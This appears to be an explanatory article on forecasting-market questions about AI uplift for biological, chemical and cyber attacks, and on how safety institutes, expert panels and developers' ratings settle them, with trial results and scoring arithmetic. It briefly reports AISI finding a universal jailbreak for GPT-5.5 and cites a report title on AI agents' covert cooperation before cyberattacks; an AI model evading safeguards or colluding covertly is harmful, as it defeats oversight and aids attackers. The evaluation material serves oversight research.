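# Government Safety Institutes and Expert Panels as Judges of Forecasting Questions on AI Uplift

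## AI uplift, forecasting questions and the bodies asked to settle them

AI uplift is the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task when using AI, compared with using other available means such as web search. The term comes up mainly in debates about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where the worry is that a chatbot could supply some of the skill that would-be attackers lack. Forecasting platforms, websites where people assign probabilities to future events, host questions about whether such uplift exists or will exist by a given date. Some question writers leave much of the decision about whether the answer was yes or no to an outside authority, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a US government agency, an international scientific report or a panel of experts.

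### Measuring uplift

Researchers measure AI uplift by comparing two groups of similar people, one with AI and one without, because nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI blocked, and the other 77 had the internet plus large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

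Five of the 76 people with only the internet finished all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with LLMs (5.2%). The risk ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, is 0.79; a ratio above 1 would mean that the AI group did better. The estimate is imprecise because so few people succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI gave no uplift.

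Other results from the same trial were more favourable to LLMs. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The gap was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pooled all the tasks. It put the typical benefit at about 1.4-fold, again with a range that included no benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a much larger benefit for work done on a computer. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. LLMs evidently help novices more with answering questions about a procedure than with carrying it out.

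Results from other studies vary just as widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several, including a laboratory study of eight people that found no evidence of uplift, a 100-person OpenAI trial that found at most mild uplift, and a controlled trial that found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for its Claude Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Whether AI "provides uplift" depends on who the users are, what they attempt, which model they have and what counts as success.

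The term "uplift" is disputed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, on the grounds that it presupposes an improvement the evidence may not show and that different research communities use it for different questions. Adjectives add to the ambiguity. One AI developer's safety policy sets a threshold at "material uplift" towards a CBRN weapon, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the policy down for not specifying how much uplift is material.

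### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question has a headline wording, a deadline, resolution criteria (the written conditions under which it settles as YES or NO), a resolver who applies them, and a score for each forecaster. *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, a small market on the play-money platform Manifold, is an example. Its headline concerns people with a high-school education, and its deadline is the end of 2029. The criteria list five routes to YES, any one of which is enough. The first is an explicit statement by AISI, its US counterpart, the industry-run Frontier Model Forum or the International AI Safety Report that AI has "materially lowered barriers" for non-experts. The other four are a government-backed study or exercise, a strong peer-reviewed study, a documented attack or foiled attempt, and a new regulation that cites the risk.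 If none of these happens by the deadline, the question would most naturally settle as NO.

In this example AISI is a possible resolution authority, a body whose published finding settles the question. A separate resolver, the person or process on the platform, reads the finding and decides whether it meets the criteria. On Manifold the resolver is usually the question's author, while on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, only the administrators can resolve a question. An error may arise because the authority is wrong about uplift or because the resolver misreads its finding.

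Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters agree to a method of scoring when they take part. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, one of them will score poorly through no fault of their own. Administrators can therefore resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, or as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but its criteria don't cover them. Both outcomes cancel the question without a YES or NO, and nobody's forecast counts. Administrators can also correct a resolution that later proves mistaken.

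Ambiguous wording can lose forecasters money as well as points. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a debt market on the exchange Kalshi where traders lost money because the headline did not match the detailed criteria.

### Scoring, and what a wrong resolution does to it

The Brier score is a standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to YES, and the outcome is 1 for YES and 0 for NO, then

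score = (p − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Metaculus reported a score of 0.108 for its community's combined forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021, though it now ranks its users by other scores.

Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a YES resolution is q, and who reports p, expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

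Suppose AI gives novices uplift before the deadline, and a forecaster had put 90% on it. A correct YES scores the forecast at (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the question resolves NO, perhaps because the named authority never published anything, the same forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A second forecaster who said 20% would have scored 0.64 under the correct resolution but scores 0.04 under the wrong one. The wrong resolution therefore ranks the second forecaster above the first, which will mislead anyone who later uses the rankings to decide whom to trust.

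A missed YES is an error in which a question resolves NO though the uplift is real. The opposite error, a false YES, does equal harm to the scores of forecasters who gave low probabilities. One such error can noticeably worsen even a long record. A forecaster who gives 90% on twenty questions that all correctly resolve YES has an average Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better. If one of the twenty is instead a missed YES, the average rises fivefold to 0.05.

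### Why question writers turn to an authority

A platform's staff could in principle read the studies and decide for themselves, but the later reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that this would take a lot of work. In the DNA-assembly task, participants had to pick the right fragments from a collection and then join them at the bench. By the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials had asked for the right fragments, yet only 12 finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many participants had requested incorrect fragments along with the correct ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the bench work with a combination and a method that could have worked. Counting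 only those 29, the success rate was 41%, compared with 21% under the original coding.

The trial's main result stands, but its implications for newer systems have changed, because part of the failure now appears to have come from bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Establishing this required specialists with access to notebooks and chat transcripts. By contrast, under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, as they stood in 2024, the platform would normally reject any question needing more than about 15 minutes of an administrator's time. The same guidelines recommend authoritative sources, and an administrator can check a sentence in an official report in a minute.

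The other reason is secrecy, since an official body may have seen evidence that no resolver ever will. AISI's chemical and biological team passes its findings directly to leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments, according to *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AI Security Institute, 2026). In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI systems but did not make the text public, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Companies may be just as secretive. In the comments on *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, another play-money market, one trader doubted that a laboratory would announce such a capability and expected at most a vague remark about "concerning" capacity.

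Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns moderators against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, since a speaker under pressure tends to choose vague or softened ones. It makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, but "material uplift" without a number hardly qualifies. A question that waits for an authority to use the phrase therefore gains the authority's expertise but also takes on the risk the checklist describes.

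### Four kinds of authority

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI tests models itself, before and after their release (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

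In the United States the closest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also runs its own tests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It has had three names, the latest since autumn 2026. That September President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes how unevenly they adopted the change. Question writers can also name other parts of the government, such as the intelligence agencies, which base their judgments largely on evidence the public cannot see.

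The International AI Safety Report is a survey of the science by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel that includes government representatives. The report synthesises existing evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's web page on the project, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Its writers do not test models.

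A convened panel is a group that someone assembles and runs to give a judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* drew on 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Metaculus has a "Resolution Council" for especially important questions, made up of one or more named people with the power to resolve them. Such panels normally assess tests run by other people.

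### What makes an authority suitable

Four properties matter when a question writer chooses among these bodies: accuracy, consistency over time, independence, and readiness to publish a clear finding.

Accuracy means that the finding matches the facts about uplift. Outsiders can seldom check this, but the laboratory trial made it possible to compare expert opinion with a measured result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand what share of the LLM group would finish the core tasks. The median answer was 27%, and the true figure was 5.2%. The 17 virology experts had a median of 40%, while the 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, had a median of 16%. The groups were small, and predicting an experiment is harder than judging a completed one. Still, the virology experts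 overestimated the most, which is a reason to look at an authority's methods as well as its credentials.

These questions stay open for years, so an authority should give the same verdict on the same evidence in 2029 as it would have given in 2026. An authority that uses the term "material" uplift without specifying an amount can change its standard without anyone noticing, and forecasters then lose points because the term's meaning has changed.

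A body that settles forecasting questions may depend on the developers whose models it examines or on the government that funds it. Some questions do not require independence from developers at all. For example, one on Metaculus depended on OpenAI's own report of CBRN risk. AISI is more independent of developers, but it works with AI companies to strengthen their safeguards, and it answers to ministers.

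The last property, readiness to publish a clear finding, is easy to overlook when an institution has good scientists. The UK government described AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 as the institute's first public overview of the field, after two years of testing. If an institute finds real uplift but tells only the companies and the security services, a question that depends solely on its public statements will resolve NO at the deadline.

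## What a question forecasts when it resolves on an official statement

When a question resolves on an official statement, forecasters are predicting the statement. Real uplift makes the statement more likely, but an authority may keep quiet about uplift that exists, and it may occasionally announce uplift that doesn't. The probability of a YES resolution therefore depends on the authority's habits as well as on the facts about AI:

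P(YES) = P(uplift) × P(statement given uplift) + P(no uplift) × P(statement given no uplift)

Take an imaginary question on whether a certain institute will state, by a deadline, that AI gives novices uplift in making biological weapons. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that such uplift will exist by then. The institute is cautious and keeps some of its work secret, so the forecaster gives it a 30% chance of making the statement if uplift exists, and a 3% chance of making it in error if uplift doesn't. These figures are only illustrative. They give

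P(YES) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.192

or about 19%. The table below spreads 1,000 imaginary cases over the possible outcomes in the same proportions.

| | Statement (YES) | No statement (NO) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| No uplift | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Total | 192 | 808 | 1,000 |

Uplift is real in 180 of the 192 cases with a statement, so a YES should raise the forecaster's belief in uplift from 60% to about 94%. A NO should lower it only to about 52%, because uplift is real in 420 of the 808 cases without a statement. The institute would probably have kept quiet whatever the facts were, so its silence is weak evidence. The resolution contradicts the facts in 432 of the 1,000 cases, and in 420 of those uplift is real but the institute made no statement.

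### Reading the price as an estimate of risk

Someone who comes across this market at 19% may conclude that forecasters consider uplift unlikely, when the forecaster behind the price thinks it more likely than not. To recover the belief from the price, a reader has to run the formula backwards. If a is the chance of a statement given uplift, and b is the chance of one without it, then

P(uplift) = (price − b) / (a − b)

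The market doesn't show *a* or *b*. A second forecaster might expect the institute to issue a statement 80% of the time when uplift exists, and would reach the same price of 19% with only a 21% chance of uplift. The price can also move for reasons unrelated to AI. If a new director made the institute more reluctant to publish, and *a* fell from 30% to 10%, the first forecaster's price would drop from 19% to about 7%.

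Two small questions on Metaculus illustrate how misleading it can be to read forecasts of official reports as forecasts of capability. Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) concerns level 1 on Google's scale of CBRN uplift, and its one forecaster expected no such report before June 2036. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) concerns Anthropic's level 4, at which AI would substantially help a state's weapons programme, and its three forecasters expected that report in October 2027. Read as forecasts of capability, the two dates would mean that AI will substantially help state programmes more than eight years before it reaches Google's level 1. Neither date deserves much weight with so few forecasters, but even a large crowd could reasonably expect two companies to report at very different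 times.

Uplift also does not translate directly into harm. In the survey of 77 forecasters and experts about the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. When respondents were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the perceived risk. A market on whether an institute will announce uplift directly forecasts only the announcement, not the uplift itself or the risk of harm that follows from it.

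### The Manifold question on CBRN uplift

The price of *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* is even harder to interpret. It was 70% in mid-September 2025, with six traders, and the question can resolve YES in five ways, some of which depend more closely than others on the facts about uplift.

- **Official statement.** Any of four sources, among them the International AI Safety Report and AISI, "explicitly states" that AI has "materially lowered barriers" to CBRN threats for people without expertise.
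- **Government study.** A peer-reviewed study with government backing, or a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) under a government contract, demonstrates "capability enhancement" for people with a high-school education. The criteria set no minimum size, although the headline says "significant".
- **Journal study.** A peer-reviewed paper in a prestigious venue presents "extensive evidence" of uplift for non-experts from at least two models. A paper in a lesser venue needs a good replication within two years.
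- **Incident.** Investigators or courts conclude that AI materially enabled an attack, or a foiled attempt, by someone with no post-secondary education in science or engineering. Indictments count as evidence, though prosecutors write those before any trial.
- **Regulation.** A new AI rule or export control explicitly cites the risk of CBRN proliferation to non-experts as a justification.

Regulation can resolve the question YES without any uplift. For example, a government may restrict exports because it fears what next year's models will do, even if every existing model is useless to a would-be attacker.

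The criteria also switch between different groups of people. "Non-experts" could include a biology graduate who has never handled a virus, and a history professor would count as having no post-secondary science education. Most readers wouldn't picture either person when they see "high-school educated people" in the headline. Reading the criteria could therefore help a trader more than thinking hard about the headline.

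Having several routes to YES changes how much a reader can learn from the resolution. Suppose, for simplicity, that the five routes were independent and that each had the imaginary institute's 30% chance of producing a YES if uplift exists and 3% chance if it doesn't. The chance of a YES from at least one route would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if uplift exists, and 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, if it doesn't. Starting again from a 60% belief in uplift, the probability of YES would be about 56%. A YES would raise the belief to 90%, slightly less than before, and a NO would lower it to 23%, a much larger drop than before. Extra routes make one institute's silence less of a problem but produce more false YESes. The real routes are not independent, since one strong study could lead to an official statement and then to a regulation. The chance of a regulation without any uplift is also surely above 3%.

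The criteria list the "UK Frontier AI Safety Institute (AISI)" and the "US AI Safety Institute (USAISI)", but neither name was current by September 2025. The question's author evidently knew the British institute's new name, because the background notes below the criteria use it. Most resolvers would presumably accept a statement from either body under its new name, but the criteria contain no rule for a body that changes its name or closes, so a trader who had bet on NO would have grounds to dispute a YES resolution. The author has also offered to update the criteria if traders think that would improve them, so the wording could change while people hold positions.

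### Whether official statements have already met the criteria

Two official publications have come close to the wording "materially lowered barriers". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". When the institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. In the institute's internal studies, novices with an LLM could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely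 to succeed.

A careful resolver could settle the Manifold question as YES on this basis. A barrier that is eroding is already lower than it was, people other than "trained specialists" are non-experts, and a 4.7-fold difference in odds is material by most standards.

An equally careful resolver could refuse. The institute wrote about the erosion of "some" barriers to "risky research", a much broader category than creating a CBRN threat, and tied that erosion to models without robust safeguards. It didn't describe the change with a word like "materially", and it cautioned that its tests don't capture everything that determines real-world impact. The 4.7-fold result concerns written protocols, so a resolver who infers from it that barriers to making a weapon have fallen is drawing a conclusion that the authority was supposed to state.

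The refusal seems the better reading, because "explicitly" would add nothing if a resolver could assemble the statement from its parts. The government-study route doesn't support a YES either. AISI is part of the government, but that route requires peer review or a contracted red-team exercise, as well as participants with a high-school education. AISI described its participants only as non-experts without a scientific background.

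The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 poses a similar problem. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a passage saying that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm". Someone who saw only that passage might well resolve YES. But the report's summary, which the blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces, says it is "difficult to assess" how far "material barriers" still constrain people seeking such weapons. "Material" here appears to mean physical obstacles such as equipment and ingredients, so a resolver searching for the question's key words would find one of them in a sentence that points towards NO. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, from the lawyers' digest Inside Privacy, says both that AI reduces barriers to harmful work and that substantial uncertainty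 remains about how much this adds to real-world risk.

Under the Manifold criteria, the resolution then depends on whether "can lower" amounts to "has materially lowered". The criteria require a considerable change that has already happened, whereas "can lower" describes only an ability. A strict resolver would keep the question open, but a lenient one could cite the same report to resolve it YES.

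### OpenAI's "High" rating

One real question on an official rating has been resolved, and its organisers changed their minds about it along the way. It was part of a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about AI in 2025. The question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN". ("Pre-mitigation" means before the company adds safeguards.) The resolution therefore depended on the developer's rating of its own system, on its own scale. At the time, OpenAI rated a model High if it let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it helped enough that anyone with basic training in a relevant field could create a CBRN threat.

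In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scale with one that had a category for biological and chemical capabilities but none for CBRN as a whole. The following month, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) announced that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous.

In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, and treated it as High in the new category. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution and switched on the matching safeguards. It did the same for GPT-5 and explained the decision in almost the same words.

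Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the question's final result as Yes. The median forecast of 30% therefore gets a Brier score of 0.49. An annulment would have left it unscored. Either decision was defensible, because OpenAI had reported a High rating for two of the four CBRN weapon types but had stopped giving the rating that the question named. The survey's question on persuasion ended without a result because OpenAI had dropped that category.

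Epoch AI also concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much LLMs could help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, seemed to have met the old definition of High. The precautionary ratings are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a company that declares High whenever it can't rule out the danger will often do so when there is no uplift. Suppose the chance of a declaration is 90% with uplift and 50% without it. A YES then raises a 60% belief in uplift only to 73%, compared with 94% for the cautious institute. A NO becomes the more informative result and lowers the belief to 23%. OpenAI's policy is still sensible for safety, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary safeguards, while a missed danger could lead to deaths.

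Metaculus hosted the same question, titled *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). In July 2025, it had nine forecasters and a community forecast of 40%. The forecast was 65% by the time Forecasting AI Futures' blog post *AI and Biological Risk* cited it. That post also discusses GPT-5, so OpenAI had already issued two High ratings by then. Forecasters who knew this had little left to predict except how the resolver would treat the change of category. A copy of the Metaculus page from July 2026 shows a forecast of 10% and no resolution.

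Precautionary ratings have also made it less reliable to use a company's safety rating as a stand-in for experimental evidence, as other question writers had done. *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* treated a laboratory's announcement of "extensive capacity" to help as too vague for a YES. Rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge would probably be enough, and the question treated this standard as roughly equivalent to OpenAI's High rating or to ASL-3, Anthropic's third safety level. That equivalence held only as long as companies assigned those levels because of positive findings. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it could no longer clearly rule out ASL-3 risks, which is a much weaker claim than having found expert-level knowledge.

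### Questions that resolve on studies and developers' reports

Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* covers more than its title suggests. It resolves YES if AI can "meaningfully improve" the ability of non-experts to carry out sophisticated cyber attacks, develop biological or nuclear weapons, or otherwise cause severe harm, so a finding about hacking alone would be enough. The question's author will rely on the developers' own reporting or, if that seems untrustworthy, on independent reports. The criteria leave open who decides that a developer is untrustworthy, and on what grounds. In June 2025, traders put the chance at 57% by the start of 2026 and 87% by the start of 2030.

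Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* relied on a study instead of a rating. In early 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each tested whether LLMs help people plan how to acquire a pandemic agent, and neither found a statistically significant effect. The question would resolve YES if a similar report found "far easier access" for the LLM group, NO if one found little change, and N/A, which annuls a Manifold question, if no such report appeared. Forecasters therefore had to predict what a report would find if one appeared, and a lack of reports could not cause the question to resolve NO when the true answer was YES. In unclear cases, the question's author and two named people would decide by majority.

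Even so, traders disagreed about whether the event had already happened. One commenter argued that OpenAI's tests of its o1 models might be enough, because experts had preferred o1-preview's answers to other experts' answers for accuracy 72% of the time. But that test compared a model with experts, while the RAND and OpenAI studies had compared people with and without a model. OpenAI had concluded from its o1 tests that the models didn't enable non-experts to create biological threats. The market stood at 63% in April 2025.

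Another Manifold question uses OpenAI's thresholds as published in December 2023, which protects forecasters from a later redefinition. But once OpenAI has moved to a new scale, it has no reason to publish findings on the old one, and the resolver has to work out whether a model would have met the old thresholds.

The Forecasting Research Institute has mostly asked about measured results rather than official statements. For its *AI-enabled biorisk memo*, experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic if AI reached certain scores on specified tests. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% for some of those results, which most of the experts thought likely only between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's existing o3 model had already achieved one of the results, a finding that didn't depend on an agency's statement.

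The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected on the laboratory trial were just as easy to settle, since the answers were the two groups' success rates. But a question that resolves on a measurement can also resolve NO when the true answer is YES. A question on whether the LLM group would do better would have resolved NO, although the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit.

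## Voluntary access to models and developers' review of findings

AISI and CAISI can report on an unreleased commercial model only if its developer gives them access, which is voluntary in Britain and the United States. The developer therefore influences which models the institutes examine, for how long and in what form, and often has a say in what they publish. This affects how likely the institutes are to report uplift when it exists.

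### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The two institutes' test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 is unusually well documented. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI would receive major new models before and after their public release, research their risks jointly with the companies, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with AISI. The memoranda weren't legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The NIST announcement contains no minimum period of access or rule about who approves publication.

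OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that this version also had problems using software tools and formatting its output. Their staff worked around these problems by adjusting the prompts and adding simple ways to recover from errors, but they cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

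The report gives the length of access only as "a limited period". Staff first ran the tests on a small set of practice tasks and looked for anything holding the model back. They fixed what they could and ran the full set, but some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. They expected real users, who have much more time, to find more ways to improve the model's performance.

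CAISI gave o1 40 challenges from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best earlier model used for comparison. AISI set 47 challenges, most of them its own. At the technical non-expert level, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next level up, both solved 46%. These tests compared o1 only with other models, so they did not measure uplift.

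The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1 on 5 December. In o1's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, OpenAI mentioned the government evaluations but said they were "not included in this report". UK AISI published its account on 18 December. A resolver with a 15 December deadline would have had no findings to read, although OpenAI had known the initial results for at least ten days.

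### The agreements in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover research and evaluations before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, that testing can take place in classified environments, and that evaluators from across government may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST didn't name those models, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement which ones CAISI examined or what it found. The announcement also contains no rule on publication.

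CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs". Neither Axios nor NIST specified what had changed, so the 2024 announcement is an unreliable guide to the current terms.

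Within a week, the Commerce Department's announcement of the new agreements had disappeared from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the link led to an error page on 11 May and later to CAISI's site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions about the removal. The removal was less serious than the headline suggests, because the missing announcement contained no test results. NIST has its own version online, dated 5 May.

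The terms of UK AISI's agreements are less clear. AISI lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The Microsoft entry gives the subjects of the work (high-risk capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience), but the list doesn't show whether a developer can change or block a report.

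### What developers may do with a finding

The companies themselves have disclosed more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has experts grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) combines details from system cards with the companies' survey answers. The table shows the terms for testing before release.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access | Publication terms |
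|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Not stated | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, AISI and private groups | More than two weeks, at most three | Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three private organisations | More than two weeks, at most three | The company writes a summary and has the final say on it |
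| Meta, Muse Spark | Private organisations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None | None |

OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely if they test the released model on their own. Results from before the release fall under a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI can in effect veto their publication. It can also ask for redactions, and it named AISI among the evaluators that had published details of pre-release work under such a review. For its system cards, OpenAI has the final say on excerpts from testers' reports, though it sends its own summaries to the testers to correct factual errors. None of the companies' answers includes a time limit for reviewing a report, so a developer could delay a finding past a question's deadline without refusing permission to publish it.

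These terms describe what the companies may do, but the index doesn't record how often they have blocked or cut a report. It also leaves unclear whether the same terms apply to CAISI, which as a government body may have negotiated better ones than a private tester. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave certain CAISI and AISI tests as examples. A missing report is therefore poor evidence that a developer suppressed anything.

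Even when a system card covers government testing, it may give few details. One of Anthropic's cards is more than 130 pages long but has less than a page on CAISI's attempts to get dangerous biological help from the model. A question writer who names AISI or CAISI as the resolution authority should decide beforehand whether a finding counts if it appears only in the developer's account.

Terms also change from one model to the next. In July 2025 answers collected by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that the longest access to its o3 model was more than two weeks, in the same range as for GPT-5.5 a year later. Google DeepMind's longest period was between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), and has since fallen. In that comparison, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had the most generous publication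 terms because its evaluators could publish after release without approval, but it commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5.

### Untested models, short tests and private findings

A developer's control over access can prevent an official statement in several ways. If a model does provide uplift, an institute will announce this only if it tests the model, detects the uplift and publishes the finding:

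P(statement given uplift) = P(tested) × P(detected if tested) × P(published if detected)

Suppose the institute has an 80% chance of testing a model, a 60% chance of detecting real uplift if it tests, and a 50% chance of announcing uplift it detects. It then makes the statement 24% of the time. In 1,000 cases of real uplift, it never tests the model in 200, tests it but misses the uplift in 320, finds the uplift but doesn't announce it in 240, and announces it in 240. A question that depends on the statement would be a missed YES in 760 cases. With these numbers, a law that guaranteed access to every model would raise the chance of a statement to 30%, while guaranteed publication would raise it to 48%.

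If a model goes untested, the institute has no finding to announce, so a question that should resolve YES can resolve NO. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing before release for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Even when a model is tested, it could give its developer's employees uplift before any authority has assessed it. Outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff had begun using it widely.

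**Short tests** also tend to make questions resolve NO when the true answer is YES. On CAISI's hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% within ten attempts but averaged 35% on a single attempt, so a question with a 40% threshold would have resolved differently depending on how many attempts were allowed. US AISI and UK AISI spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and warned that their results might understate what the model could do. In 2026 UK AISI found that giving AI agents more computing power changed both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

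A rushed test can occasionally cause a false YES if it understates the performance of the comparison group more than that of the model. Software built around a new model may not suit older ones, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. An uplift trial could likewise overstate the model's benefit if the internet-only group had too little time to find good sources.

If an institute finds uplift but keeps the finding private, this causes a missed YES. Keeping reassuring results private can instead cause a false YES. For example, if an institute runs four independent trials of a model that gives no uplift, and each has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck, the chance of at least one positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the institute publishes one positive trial and keeps the other three private, the resolver sees what looks like clear evidence of uplift.

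Another source of false YESes is a difference between the model that the institute tests and the one that the public can use. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said that its own testing had confirmed the fix, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not verify the final configuration. If a question asks whether ordinary users can get past the safeguards, a resolver who relies on AISI's result will produce a false YES if the fix worked. Requiring AISI to have tested the final version would lead to a missed YES if the fix failed.

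The same problem arises whenever developers remove safeguards for testing. The test can show what the model is capable of, but most users will never have access to that version. Resolution criteria for an uplift question should therefore specify whether the finding must be about the model with or without safeguards.

### Voluntary access or legal powers

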